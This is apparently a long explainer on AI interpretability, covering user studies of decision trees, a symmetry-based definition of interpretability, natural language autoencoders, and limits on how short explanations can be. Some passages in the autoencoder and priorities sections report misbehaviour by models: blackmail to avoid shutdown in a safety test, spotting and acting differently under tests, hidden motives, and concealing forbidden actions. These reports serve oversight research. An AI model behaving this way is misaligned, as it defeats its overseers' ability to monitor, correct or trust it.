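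*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies of 168 people each, one with school staff and one with people who work in real estate. Each participant used two of four systems: a decision tree, a linear formula, a black box, and a black box with SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. Participants predicted an output and named the feature that mattered most to the model overall. On average, they did about as well with the black boxes as with the tree and the formula.

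People who saw the tree had the most trouble naming the most important feature. In the housing study, 30 of them chose the size of the living area, 24 the size above ground, 20 the house grade and 2 the view. Of the 84 people who saw the linear formula, 71 chose the house grade. Bell and colleagues explain that people who saw the tree tended to pick the feature at the root or at one of the last tests, even though the instructions gave the importance of each feature.

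The loan tree shows why the root is a poor guide to which question matters most. The tree starts with low income, but changing only that answer alters the decision for just 4 of the 16 possible applicants, while changing only the debt answer alters it for 12. A tree that makes the same decisions could even start with short employment, which never affects the decision, and then repeat the same tests on both branches.

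The evidence from Bell and colleagues has limits. In the education study, 65 of 83 tree readers agreed on one feature, so there was much less confusion than in the housing study. Participants also saw a single student or house when they were asked about the model overall. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that this misled some people and probably made the scores too low. Everyone had also received information about which features mattered, so the good results for black boxes don't show that people can understand one without that information. The results do suggest that a tree diagram can distract people from a correct answer they already have.

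More recent experiments test which form of explanation works for which task. For *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) collected 27,600 answers from 340 people. They trained neural networks to classify wines or mushrooms from six features, then showed participants an approximation of the network as a decision tree, a set of linear weights, or both. Weights helped most with wine, whose features had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, whose features did not. Participants predicted less accurately when they had to remember the rules than when they could read them. They also did worse at changing a feature to get a different output than at predicting the output. Similarly, the path through the loan tree lets B reproduce the refusal but not work out how to avoid it.

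The trees and weights in that study approximated a neural network, so it tested how well people use an explanation, not how well they understand a model that is itself a tree. *ReShap* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which 50 people look at a decision tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man and infer its next move. Each person completes four trials with the same tree. High accuracy would show that people can read this tree, but without a comparison group it would not show that seeing the tree helped them.

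### Whether people need to see the model at all

Sokol and Vogt also claim that comprehension requires transparency. This is hard to dispute if comprehension means knowing how a model works inside, since that requires some information about the inside. But if comprehension means knowing what the model will do, the claim is false, because an outsider who submits all 16 possible loan applications can work out the rule "(L and P) or D" without ever seeing the lender's model. Sokol and Vogt partly accept this, saying that an algorithm can find true but incomplete statements about a model's behaviour just by changing the inputs and recording the outputs.

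Their own remedy for large trees also shows that the audience doesn't need access to the model. If an algorithm extracts a short rule from the tree and the lender sends that rule to the applicant, the applicant may understand the decision without having seen the tree. Only the people who run the algorithm need access, and the applicant has to trust them.

People can sometimes predict what a very complicated model will do without seeing how it works. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants were told nothing about the algorithm. They then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher.

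Popowski and colleagues had proposed that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions. People must readily recognise the idea behind it, that idea must form a single concept, and people must apply the concept in the same way as the algorithm. Participants predicted most accurately when an algorithm met all three conditions, and their accuracy was close to random guessing when it failed any of them. Some of the predictable algorithms used large language models, and some of the unpredictable ones only counted words, so people didn't need to see an algorithm to predict it, and simple algorithms weren't always predictable.

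However, choosing the higher-ranked of two posts is a fairly undemanding test of understanding. Popowski and colleagues say that a person's mental model, their internal picture of how a system behaves, does not have to describe the system's inner workings. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also tests understanding by having people predict an AI's decisions, in 20 trials with two possible answers each. It treats prediction as only one of several abilities that make up understanding, and separately asks participants to put the rule into words.

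Giving people an explanation in place of access may not help either. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs, most of them with help from an image model. People working alone were wrong by 10.0 years on average. Seeing the model's guess reduced the error to 8.4 years, and it was 8.0 when a saliency map was added and 8.7 when the added map was random. The differences between a real map, a random map and no map were not statistically significant. Participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for how understandable and reasonable they were, not far below the 5.37 they gave the real ones.

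### Defining interpretability by what a user can think

If the same model can be clear to one person and baffling to another, a definition of interpretability could include the person. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a definition, which is meant to be precise enough for researchers to test models against it and design models that meet it. The paper calls its four conditions symmetries because each requires something to stay the same when people translate or simplify a model.

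The first condition, inference equivariance, requires that the user can correctly predict the model's outputs. Let f be the model, g the user's mental model, and t a translation of inputs and outputs into terms the user understands. Then g(t(x)) = t(f(x)) must hold for every input x. Translating an input and then predicting the output must give the user the same answer as running the model and then translating its output.

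Barbiero and colleagues consider this condition necessary but not sufficient, for three reasons. There may be too many inputs to check. The translation may distort the meaning of the model's terms. And a user may predict every output while having the wrong idea of how the model produces it. For example, someone who thinks the lender applies the rule "(L and P) or D" will predict every output of the points score without knowing that it adds up points.

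Their illustration of the first problem contains a mistake. They say that checking every 10 by 10 image of black or white pixels would take more evaluations than there are atoms in the observable universe. There are 2^100 such images, or about 1.27 × 10^30, while the number of atoms is usually estimated at around 10^80. The comparison would be correct for images of 17 by 17 pixels. But checking every 10 by 10 image is still impossible in practice, since a computer that checked a billion images per second would need about 40 trillion years.

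The second condition, information invariance, addresses this problem by requiring that people can replace the input with something much smaller that keeps everything relevant to the output. Suppose a model reports whether more than 50 of the 100 pixels are black. A user can replace each image with its number of black pixels, which reduces the table from about 10^30 rows to 101. Once the user knows this number, nothing else about the image helps to predict the output. Barbiero and colleagues write this as I(Y; X | Z) = 0, where X is the image, Z the number and Y the output. In the loan model, the user can ignore short employment, which reduces the table from 16 rows to 8.

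The third condition, concept-closure invariance, requires a translation to preserve meaning. Translating "black" as the French "noir" meets this condition because both words apply to the same objects. But if a lender's "high debt" means debts above 40% of income, an applicant who takes it to mean missed payments will misread the rule even though they can see it. Barbiero and colleagues say this is why even decision trees can be uninterpretable when they test individual pixels instead of concepts that people use.

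The fourth condition, structural invariance, requires the model to have a form that the user can reason about. Their example is a model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It computes the score α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β and turns it into a probability. The score is α + β if exactly one input is 1, and β otherwise.

A student who can think only in weighted sums needs a formula of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. To match the model when at most one input is 1, the student must set b = β and both weights to α. The formula then gives 2α + β when both inputs are 1, but the model gives β, so no weighted sum works unless α is zero. A researcher who can also use the term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, can subtract 2α times this term and match the model exactly. The model therefore meets the condition for the researcher but not for the student.

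### Objections to a definition based on mental models

Barbiero and colleagues discuss a view they attribute to Murphy, that interpretability will never have a universal mathematical definition, partly because it depends on the user and the task. They reply that their definition can be universal because it includes the user. The same four conditions apply to everyone, but the answers can differ from one user to another.

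However, Barbiero and colleagues take as given which models the user can think with, so someone still has to specify them. The tree of depth 20 meets the fourth condition if the user can reason about decision trees of any size, but not if the user can only handle trees with up to ten leaves. The definition does not set this limit, so researchers would have to find it through experiments like those with the apartment prices.

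The limit may also vary with the task, even for the same person. Before their main experiment, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while using weights and rules, and identified three reasoning strategies for predicting an output and four for changing it. A tree could therefore be interpretable to an applicant checking a refusal but not to the same applicant planning a new application.

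The informal and formal versions of the first condition also differ. The informal version requires the user to predict the model's outputs correctly, while the formal version requires only that a matching model exist among those the user can think with. The researcher in the example could represent the two-input model but might never work out the right formula. A model can therefore pass the formal test even though its user predicts its outputs badly.

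Another objection is that four conditions may be too few, since researchers don't agree on how to formalise properties such as simplicity. Barbiero and colleagues present the claim that four are enough as a hypothesis, and answer that they can add or refine conditions later. That is reasonable for a research programme, but a model that meets the definition today might fail a later version of it.

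People who can predict a model's outputs do not necessarily use the model well. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients predicted its outputs best, but they were no more likely to follow its advice when they should have. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore think that researchers cannot measure interpretability directly and should instead measure how well people perform particular tasks. For the large tree, this would mean testing separately whether applicants can predict a decision, find out how to change it, and notice when it is wrong.

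## Describing a language model in plain English

People can read a decision tree, even if it is too long to take in. A language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, so people can read about its workings only if someone first writes a description. We could therefore also define a transparent model as one that has a human-readable description. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly defines interpretability as the practice of explaining what AI systems are doing in terms that humans can understand. Chalmers distinguishes interpretability from "explainability" by audience: explainability is for ordinary people, such as a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis, and interpretability is for scientists and AI researchers.

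The definition doesn't specify what the description should cover. For the loan score, the rule "(L and P) or D" describes what the model computes, and adding up the points describes how it computes it. Researchers who reverse engineer language models have usually wanted to know how the models compute their outputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early statement of this aim by Elhage and colleagues, who compared the task to turning a compiled program back into "human-readable source code."

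Even a description of a model's internals may not explain how the model works. Chalmers separates research on the algorithms a model follows from research on what its internal states represent. Someone could know that a pattern of activity represents Paris without knowing how the model uses that pattern.

The word "has" is ambiguous too. The rule "(L and P) or D" matched the points score from the day the lender chose the points. In that sense the description already existed, but it couldn't help an applicant until somebody found it and checked it. Owning a correct description isn't enough either. Four yes/no features give 16 kinds of applicant, and so 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules for deciding who gets a loan. A book listing all of them would contain the right one, but its owner wouldn't know which one it was. For a language model, people therefore need both a description and some evidence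 that it is true.

### From an activation to English and back

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method for producing such descriptions automatically. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how to translate a model's activations into English, one at a time. An activation is a list of numbers that one of the model's layers computes as the model processes a token (a word or part of a word). An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into a more restricted form, which here is ordinary text.

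The method uses two modified copies of the language model. Researchers first run some text through the original model and record an activation from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through. They insert this activation into a prompt for one of the copies, the verbalizer, at a place where the numbers for a word would normally go. The prompt asks for a description, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages, limited to under 500 tokens. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only these passages and must output a list of numbers as close as possible to the original activation.

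Training uses the distance between the two lists, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. It adjusts the reconstructor to make this distance smaller. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer by making outputs with higher rewards more likely, and a description gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, which is useful because nobody knows what they would be.

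This reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a text. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting style. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

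The researchers checked the finished system for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse. This suggests that most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the text, though it doesn't show that the text is accurate.

### What a score of 0.6 to 0.8 means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the quality of the reconstructions by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

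FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A system that ignored the description and always guessed the average activation would have an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction would have an FVE of 1. Real activations are very long lists of numbers, but two short ones can show the calculation. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor outputs (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each output has a squared error of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64.

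After the initial training on summaries, the FVE was typically about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the paper. The formula compares lists of numbers, not the truth of the statements in a description, so a score of 0.64 doesn't mean that 64% of the statements are true.

The descriptions did become more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on information known in advance, such as traits of a user that a model could infer from the conversation. Scores rose for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the system for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. The proportion of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat even as reconstruction improved.

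### Replacing a rabbit with a mouse

The researchers also tested whether a description was related to what the model would do next. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model would normally continue, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had started the second line.

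The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse," "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese." The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they subtracted one from the other to get a list of numbers representing the edit. They scaled this list and added it to the model's own activation at the line break, a technique called steering.

With enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house," in roughly equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse." The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat." When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding the difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. But the same replacement consistently produced "mouse"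 in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

The edited description was full of the word "mouse," so the steering might have made that word more likely without changing any plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise this problem and report another experiment that avoids it. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random list. The edit did not name an odd number, so this is better evidence that the description contained something the choice depended on. However, the model's behaviour in this setting changed with small details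 of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public service.

The method also helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user's supposed native language long before it switched languages. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

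Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another test, in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that the company had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The auditor still failed in most attempts, so a readable description of the model's activations was far from a reliable account of its motives.

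### Whether the text explains or only identifies

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation, because a reconstructor can rebuild an activation from text that identifies it, even if the text doesn't accurately describe what the activation does.

Their example is a description with two parts. The first lists words, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately," that activate an internal state, and the second interprets the state as a decision to soften bad news. These words may be enough for the reconstructor, in which case deleting the second part would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only if the new wording moved the reconstruction closer to the original activation or further from it, which does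 not necessarily depend on whether the claim is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims that were related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that claims raise the score by being close to the right topic, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. All of these claims were about the text the model was reading, not the model's own processing, so the experiment can't show whether true accounts of what a model is doing score higher than false ones.

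Šekrst and Geld prefer the standard set by an earlier Anthropic experiment. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first activated an internal feature for Texas and then used it to reach the answer, Austin. (Interpretability researchers use "feature" for an internal pattern that stands for a concept, whereas the loan model's features are facts about the applicant.) When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento." If the model had gone straight from Dallas to Austin, the replacement should not have had this effect.

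The Texas test supports a claim about how the model reached its answer, which a good reconstruction cannot do. Šekrst and Geld imagine a reconstructor that recovers only the idea of Texas. The descriptions "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" would then get the same score, although only the first tells the reader how Texas comes into the calculation.

The test also has weaknesses. The researchers found the Texas feature in a replacement model, which they had trained to imitate the original while being easier to inspect. Like the imitations of COMPAS, a replacement can produce the right outputs through a different process. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, so the prediction would probably have failed if the replacement were badly wrong. Analyzing this single question also took a great deal of human work.

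The rhyme and reward experiments are also interventions, so the descriptions of those activations are supported by more than a reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld reply that the support comes from the steering and that the score adds none. They also suggest that the reward experiment shows only that some internal state affects the choice between odd and even numbers. That state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of output.

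### Beliefs, goals and mere mentions

This last point matters because the descriptions often sound like reports of thoughts. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. It did not, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but a description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Anthropic reports that descriptions showed signs that the model suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

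Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for interpreting AI systems in terms of beliefs, desires and similar attitudes. Each attitude has a content, such as "it is hot outside," and a relation to that content, such as believing it or wanting it. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough to identify the content, because "kill" and "humans" would be active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans." Even someone who knew the whole sentence would still need to know whether the system has it as a goal, believes it, or is only supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers's long-term aim is to build systems that record an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time, which he calls "thought logging."

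Chalmers doesn't require an AI system to have a mind for this, and suggests that even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. The thermostat also shows why interventions are useful. If someone changes the stored temperature to 75 degrees, the heating turns off. If they change the goal to 75 degrees instead, it stays on. A description that only mentioned "75 degrees" would fit both changes, even though they have different effects on the heating.

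By this standard, the evidence that Claude recognises tests is incomplete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic and steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. Signs of suspicion in the descriptions generally rose and fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only a prompt's artificial style or a benchmark's formatting would respond in the same way. The experiments show that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested.

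Šekrst and Geld think the method is weakest where people need it most. Its developers recommend checking the descriptions by independent means, but nobody can look up the true goals of a model that may be hiding them. This slightly overstates the problem, because researchers can steer such a model without knowing its goals, as Šekrst and Geld themselves recommend. They propose editing one claim in a description and seeing whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, researchers should mark the claim as unverified. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also recommend separating claims that identify a state from claims about its purpose, and using stricter checks when a mistake would be more serious. These checks could eliminate many false accounts, though several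 rival accounts might still predict the same behaviour.

### What the developers say the method cannot do

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make many of the same points. Their descriptions often contained made-up details. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history referred to a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and use these themes to form hypotheses.

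False details about a text are easy to catch by reading it, but false claims about a model's reasoning are much harder to detect. The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it may guess things that the activation doesn't contain, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which sentence. Some information may also be impossible to put into words this way. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger even if other methods can detect it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude can report on only a small set of its representations, and that it does much more processing automatically.

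Another obstacle is the amount of computation required. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. At that length, the descriptions for a single layer would total about five million tokens.

The method's most important limitation for the proposed definition of transparency is that it only describes what an activation encodes at one point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that it currently gives no insight into how representations combine across layers or which algorithms the model follows. Even perfectly accurate descriptions would leave out how the model works. If transparency only requires a readable account of what some internal states represent, the method can make a language model partly transparent, but this falls well short of human-readable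 source code.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Lindsey gives several practical reasons why the Anthropic team turned from explaining whole networks to work that benefits safety sooner. One is that people may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes tools that inspect activations directly more urgent.

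AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so, and which parts of the situation influenced it. They can often make progress on these questions without a complete description of the model. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could try to solve directly, as Smith describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

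These decisions reflect what the teams think they can achieve soon and what seems most urgent. They don't show that a complete description is impossible, because whether one is possible is a mathematical question.

### The shortest possible description

Some models certainly have complete descriptions that are much shorter than their list of weights. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses a measure called Kolmogorov complexity to make this precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that gives the right output for every input:

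K(g) = the smallest |p| such that U(p, x) = g(x) for every input x

Here g is the function, p is a program, |p| is its length and U is a fixed general-purpose computer. Choosing a different computer or programming language changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on g. No general procedure can calculate K exactly, but we can still prove things about it.

A function's Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how the function is written down. The loan rule, the points score and the table of 16 decisions all have the same complexity because they compute the same function. A network with a trillion weights would too, if it made exactly the same loan decisions. So the number of weights alone doesn't rule out a short description of the function a network computes. But "(L and P) or D" would describe only what that network computes, and an account of how its weights produce the result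 might be extremely long.

Rao proves that any explanation with a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must give a different output from the model on some input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function and have the same complexity. A completely faithful explanation of Rudin's black box would therefore be the same function as the black box, but could still be far shorter than the list of weights.

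The tree of depth 20 shows that most functions have no such shortcut. With 20 yes/no features, a complete table of decisions needs 1,048,576 bits, one for each kind of applicant, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible tables. Rao points out that there are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs with at most k bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the table. But lenders don't pick their tables at random, and training doesn't produce random functions, so we can conclude little from this about any particular model. An argument that real language models lack short descriptions has to rely on their good performance on difficult tasks.

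### A trade-off between performance and description length

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove an inequality that does this. For any input x, any output y and any complete explanation e of the AI's behaviour on x,

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

- Q(y | x) is the probability that the AI gives output y for input x. If y is the right answer, a good AI gives it a high probability, which makes −log Q(y | x) small.
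- |e| is the length of the explanation in characters, and L is the largest number of bits needed to store one character.
- C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x.
- c is a constant that does not depend on the AI, the input or the output.

The reason is similar to the idea behind file compression. A complete explanation lets a computer calculate the probability the AI assigns to each answer. The computer can then give likely answers short codes and unlikely answers longer ones, so the answer y needs about −log Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and this code together form a program that turns x into y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. The remaining logarithm on the left accounts for the extra bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

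Suppose no program shorter than 10,000 bits can turn a certain question into its right answer, and the AI gives that answer with a probability of 1 in 1,024. The first term is then 10 bits. If each character takes 7 bits and the constant is small enough to ignore, the explanation must be at least about 1,420 characters long. An AI that was less likely to give the right answer could have a shorter explanation, because the first term would be larger.

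Suzuki and Wang also prove the inequality for averages over all questions and answers in the environment where the AI operates. They conclude that four things can't all be true at once: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret the explanation. In most applications people can't simplify the environment and won't accept a worse AI or an explanation they can't interpret, so Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness.

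The result applies to a very wide range of AI systems and to explanations in any style, but its definition of a completely faithful explanation is demanding. A fixed program must be able to read the explanation and calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. An English summary that only gives people a good idea of what a chatbot will say does not qualify. The definition also concerns behaviour, so an explanation can describe what the AI computes without describing how. Suzuki and Wang note that treating a model's internal states as part of its output extends the result to the inside of the model.

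A long explanation is necessary only when the environment calls for complex answers and the AI can predict them well. For example, an AI that recites an encyclopedia article when given its title needs a long explanation, because the title doesn't contain the article's text. But if the right output is a new series of 1,000 coin tosses every time, the best possible AI gives every series the same probability, and one line describes it completely, even though the outputs are complex. The inequality still holds in this case because −log Q is 1,000 bits, which counts as poor performance.

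A description that covers a single question never has to be much longer than the answer, because a program can contain the answer and print it. The explanation in the example above would fill only a few paragraphs. For a single loan decision, the inequality sets almost no minimum length, since a very short program can print "refuse." A description becomes unmanageably long when it has to cover many questions whose answers have little in common. A million unrelated answers of 10,000 bits each would require about 10 billion bits.

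Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that it is a hypothesis that real environments are this complex. Nobody can calculate the complexity of everything people might ask a chatbot. Their evidence is that computers could not generate text well until large language models appeared, which suggests that no short program can do it. The inference is plausible, but the evidence only shows that nobody had found such a program.

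### Short, readable and partial descriptions

Suzuki and Wang assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, because people can read and remember a limited amount, and they don't define interpretability directly. This assumption is enough for their proof, since anything that rules out short explanations also rules out interpretable ones. People can easily understand some very long texts if they are regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. Suzuki and Wang argue that the inequality rules these out too, because such a text always has a short equivalent, in this case an instruction to repeat "01."

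The reverse doesn't follow, because a short description can still be unreadable. A program may be short because its author has compressed it into a form that people can't understand. Šekrst and Geld imagine a similar case for natural language autoencoders, in which the verbalizer writes gibberish that the reconstructor can decode perfectly. Even a short, readable program might take so many steps to run that nobody could work out its output, and Suzuki and Wang's result doesn't account for computing time. So proving that a language model has a short complete description would not show that the model is simulatable in Lipton's sense.

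This result does not apply to partial descriptions. Rao shows that a local explanation, which only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs, can be much simpler than a global one. A partial description can also state only one fact about the whole model, such as "short employment never changes the outcome" for the loan score.

Suzuki and Wang write that people who design AI governance should assume that explanations will remain unfaithful. Their theorem supports the weaker claim that short explanations of capable models in complex environments will be incomplete. An incomplete explanation may contain no false statements, as when a lender correctly tells an applicant that high debt alone was enough to refuse the loan.

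## Short sufficient reasons for single decisions

The statement "high debt alone was enough to refuse the loan" explains one refusal, but it also makes a claim about everyone else with high debt, namely that the model would refuse them too. Researchers call the facts in such a statement a sufficient reason, or a certificate. A set of an input's feature values is a sufficient reason for the model's output if every input with those values gets the same output, whatever its other features are. In symbols, a set S of features is a sufficient reason for the output f(x) if

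f(z) = f(x) for every input z that agrees with x on all the features in S.

Nobody can take in a decision tree with a million leaves, but people might understand it one decision at a time if every applicant could get a sufficient reason with two or three conditions. This only works if such short reasons exist and somebody can find them.

### The reasons for two refusals

The loan model refuses anyone who has high debt (D) or has both a low income (L) and a previous default (P). Applicant A has a low income, a previous default and short employment, but not high debt. A's low income and previous default are together a sufficient reason for the refusal, because the model refuses in all four combinations of the other two answers. If either one were absent and A's other three answers stayed the same, A would get the loan, so every sufficient reason for A must include both. A sufficient reason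 is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient, so {L, P} is A's only minimal reason.

Applicant B has a low income, a previous default and high debt. High debt alone is enough for the model to refuse B, so {D} is a minimal reason. A reason that doesn't include debt must guarantee refusal even for people without high debt, and the model refuses those people only if they have both a low income and a previous default. B's only other minimal reason is therefore {L, P}. The smallest sufficient reason is the one with the fewest features, which for B is {D}.

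Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that a minimal reason can be much longer than the smallest one. A model with d features can have a minimal reason of size 1 and others of size d − 1. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has high debt or all of 19 other problems. For an applicant with all 20 problems, high debt is a minimal reason, and so is the list of the 19 others.

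Exact reasons can also be long because of a few rare exceptions, so Blanc and colleagues allow some errors. They call a set C of features an ε-error certificate for x if

Pr[f(y) ≠ f(x) | y agrees with x on C] ≤ ε,

where y is a random input and all inputs are equally likely. For Applicant A, low income alone has an error of 25%, because the model refuses six of the eight kinds of applicant with a low income.

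Allowing errors can make a reason much shorter. Suppose a lender looks at 20 yes-or-no features and normally refuses applicants with high debt and approves everyone else. One refused applicant, X, has high debt. The lender's only exceptions are the 19 kinds of applicant who also have high debt but differ from X in exactly one other feature, all of whom it approves. Changing any single feature would therefore get X the loan, so X's only exact reason lists all 20. But "high debt" alone is wrong for just 19 of the 524,288 kinds of applicant who have it, an error rate of less than 0.004%.

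Error-tolerant reasons behave oddly in one respect. If we add the fact that A does not have high debt to the fact that A has a low income, the error rises from 25% to 50%, since the model refuses only two of the four kinds of applicant who match both. The longer reason contains more true information about A but is a worse guide to A's refusal. Exact reasons don't have this problem, because adding features to a sufficient reason never makes it insufficient. (This also means that a lender can pad a true reason with irrelevant conditions.)

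### Comparing models by how hard they are to explain

The amount of computation needed to find a sufficient reason depends on the model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, propose using this difference to compare types of model. They wanted a formal test of claims such as "linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks," which Lipton had criticised because "interpretable" was undefined. They define one type of model as more interpretable than another with respect to a particular question if that question is computationally easier to answer for the first type.

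They apply the definition to decision trees, neural networks and linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, as the loan score does. All features and outputs are yes/no. Their results for trees also hold for a more general kind of diagram in which branches can rejoin.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the output? | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
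| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| If we fix some features, how many of the possible inputs get a "yes"? | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The entries are complexity classes, which sort problems by how the work grows as the model and the input get larger.

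- **PTIME** contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.
- **NP** contains yes/no problems for which a computer can check a "yes" in polynomial time if someone supplies the right hint. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give such a method for all of them.
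- **coNP** is the same with "no" in place of "yes."
- **Σ₂ᵖ** contains problems for which a computer could check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right hint, if it could also get instant answers to NP problems.
- **#P** contains counting problems, which ask how many hints would work rather than whether one exists.

The row about checking a given reason shows how the classes apply. In a tree, a computer can do this in one pass by crossing out every branch that contradicts the fixed features and seeing whether all the leaves it can still reach hold the same decision. Neural networks have no such shortcut in general, but one applicant who has the fixed features and gets a different decision proves that the reason fails. That applicant is the hint for a "no," so the problem is in coNP. Finding a short reason for a network's decision is harder still, because the computer has to solve this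 coNP problem just to check a proposed set of features.

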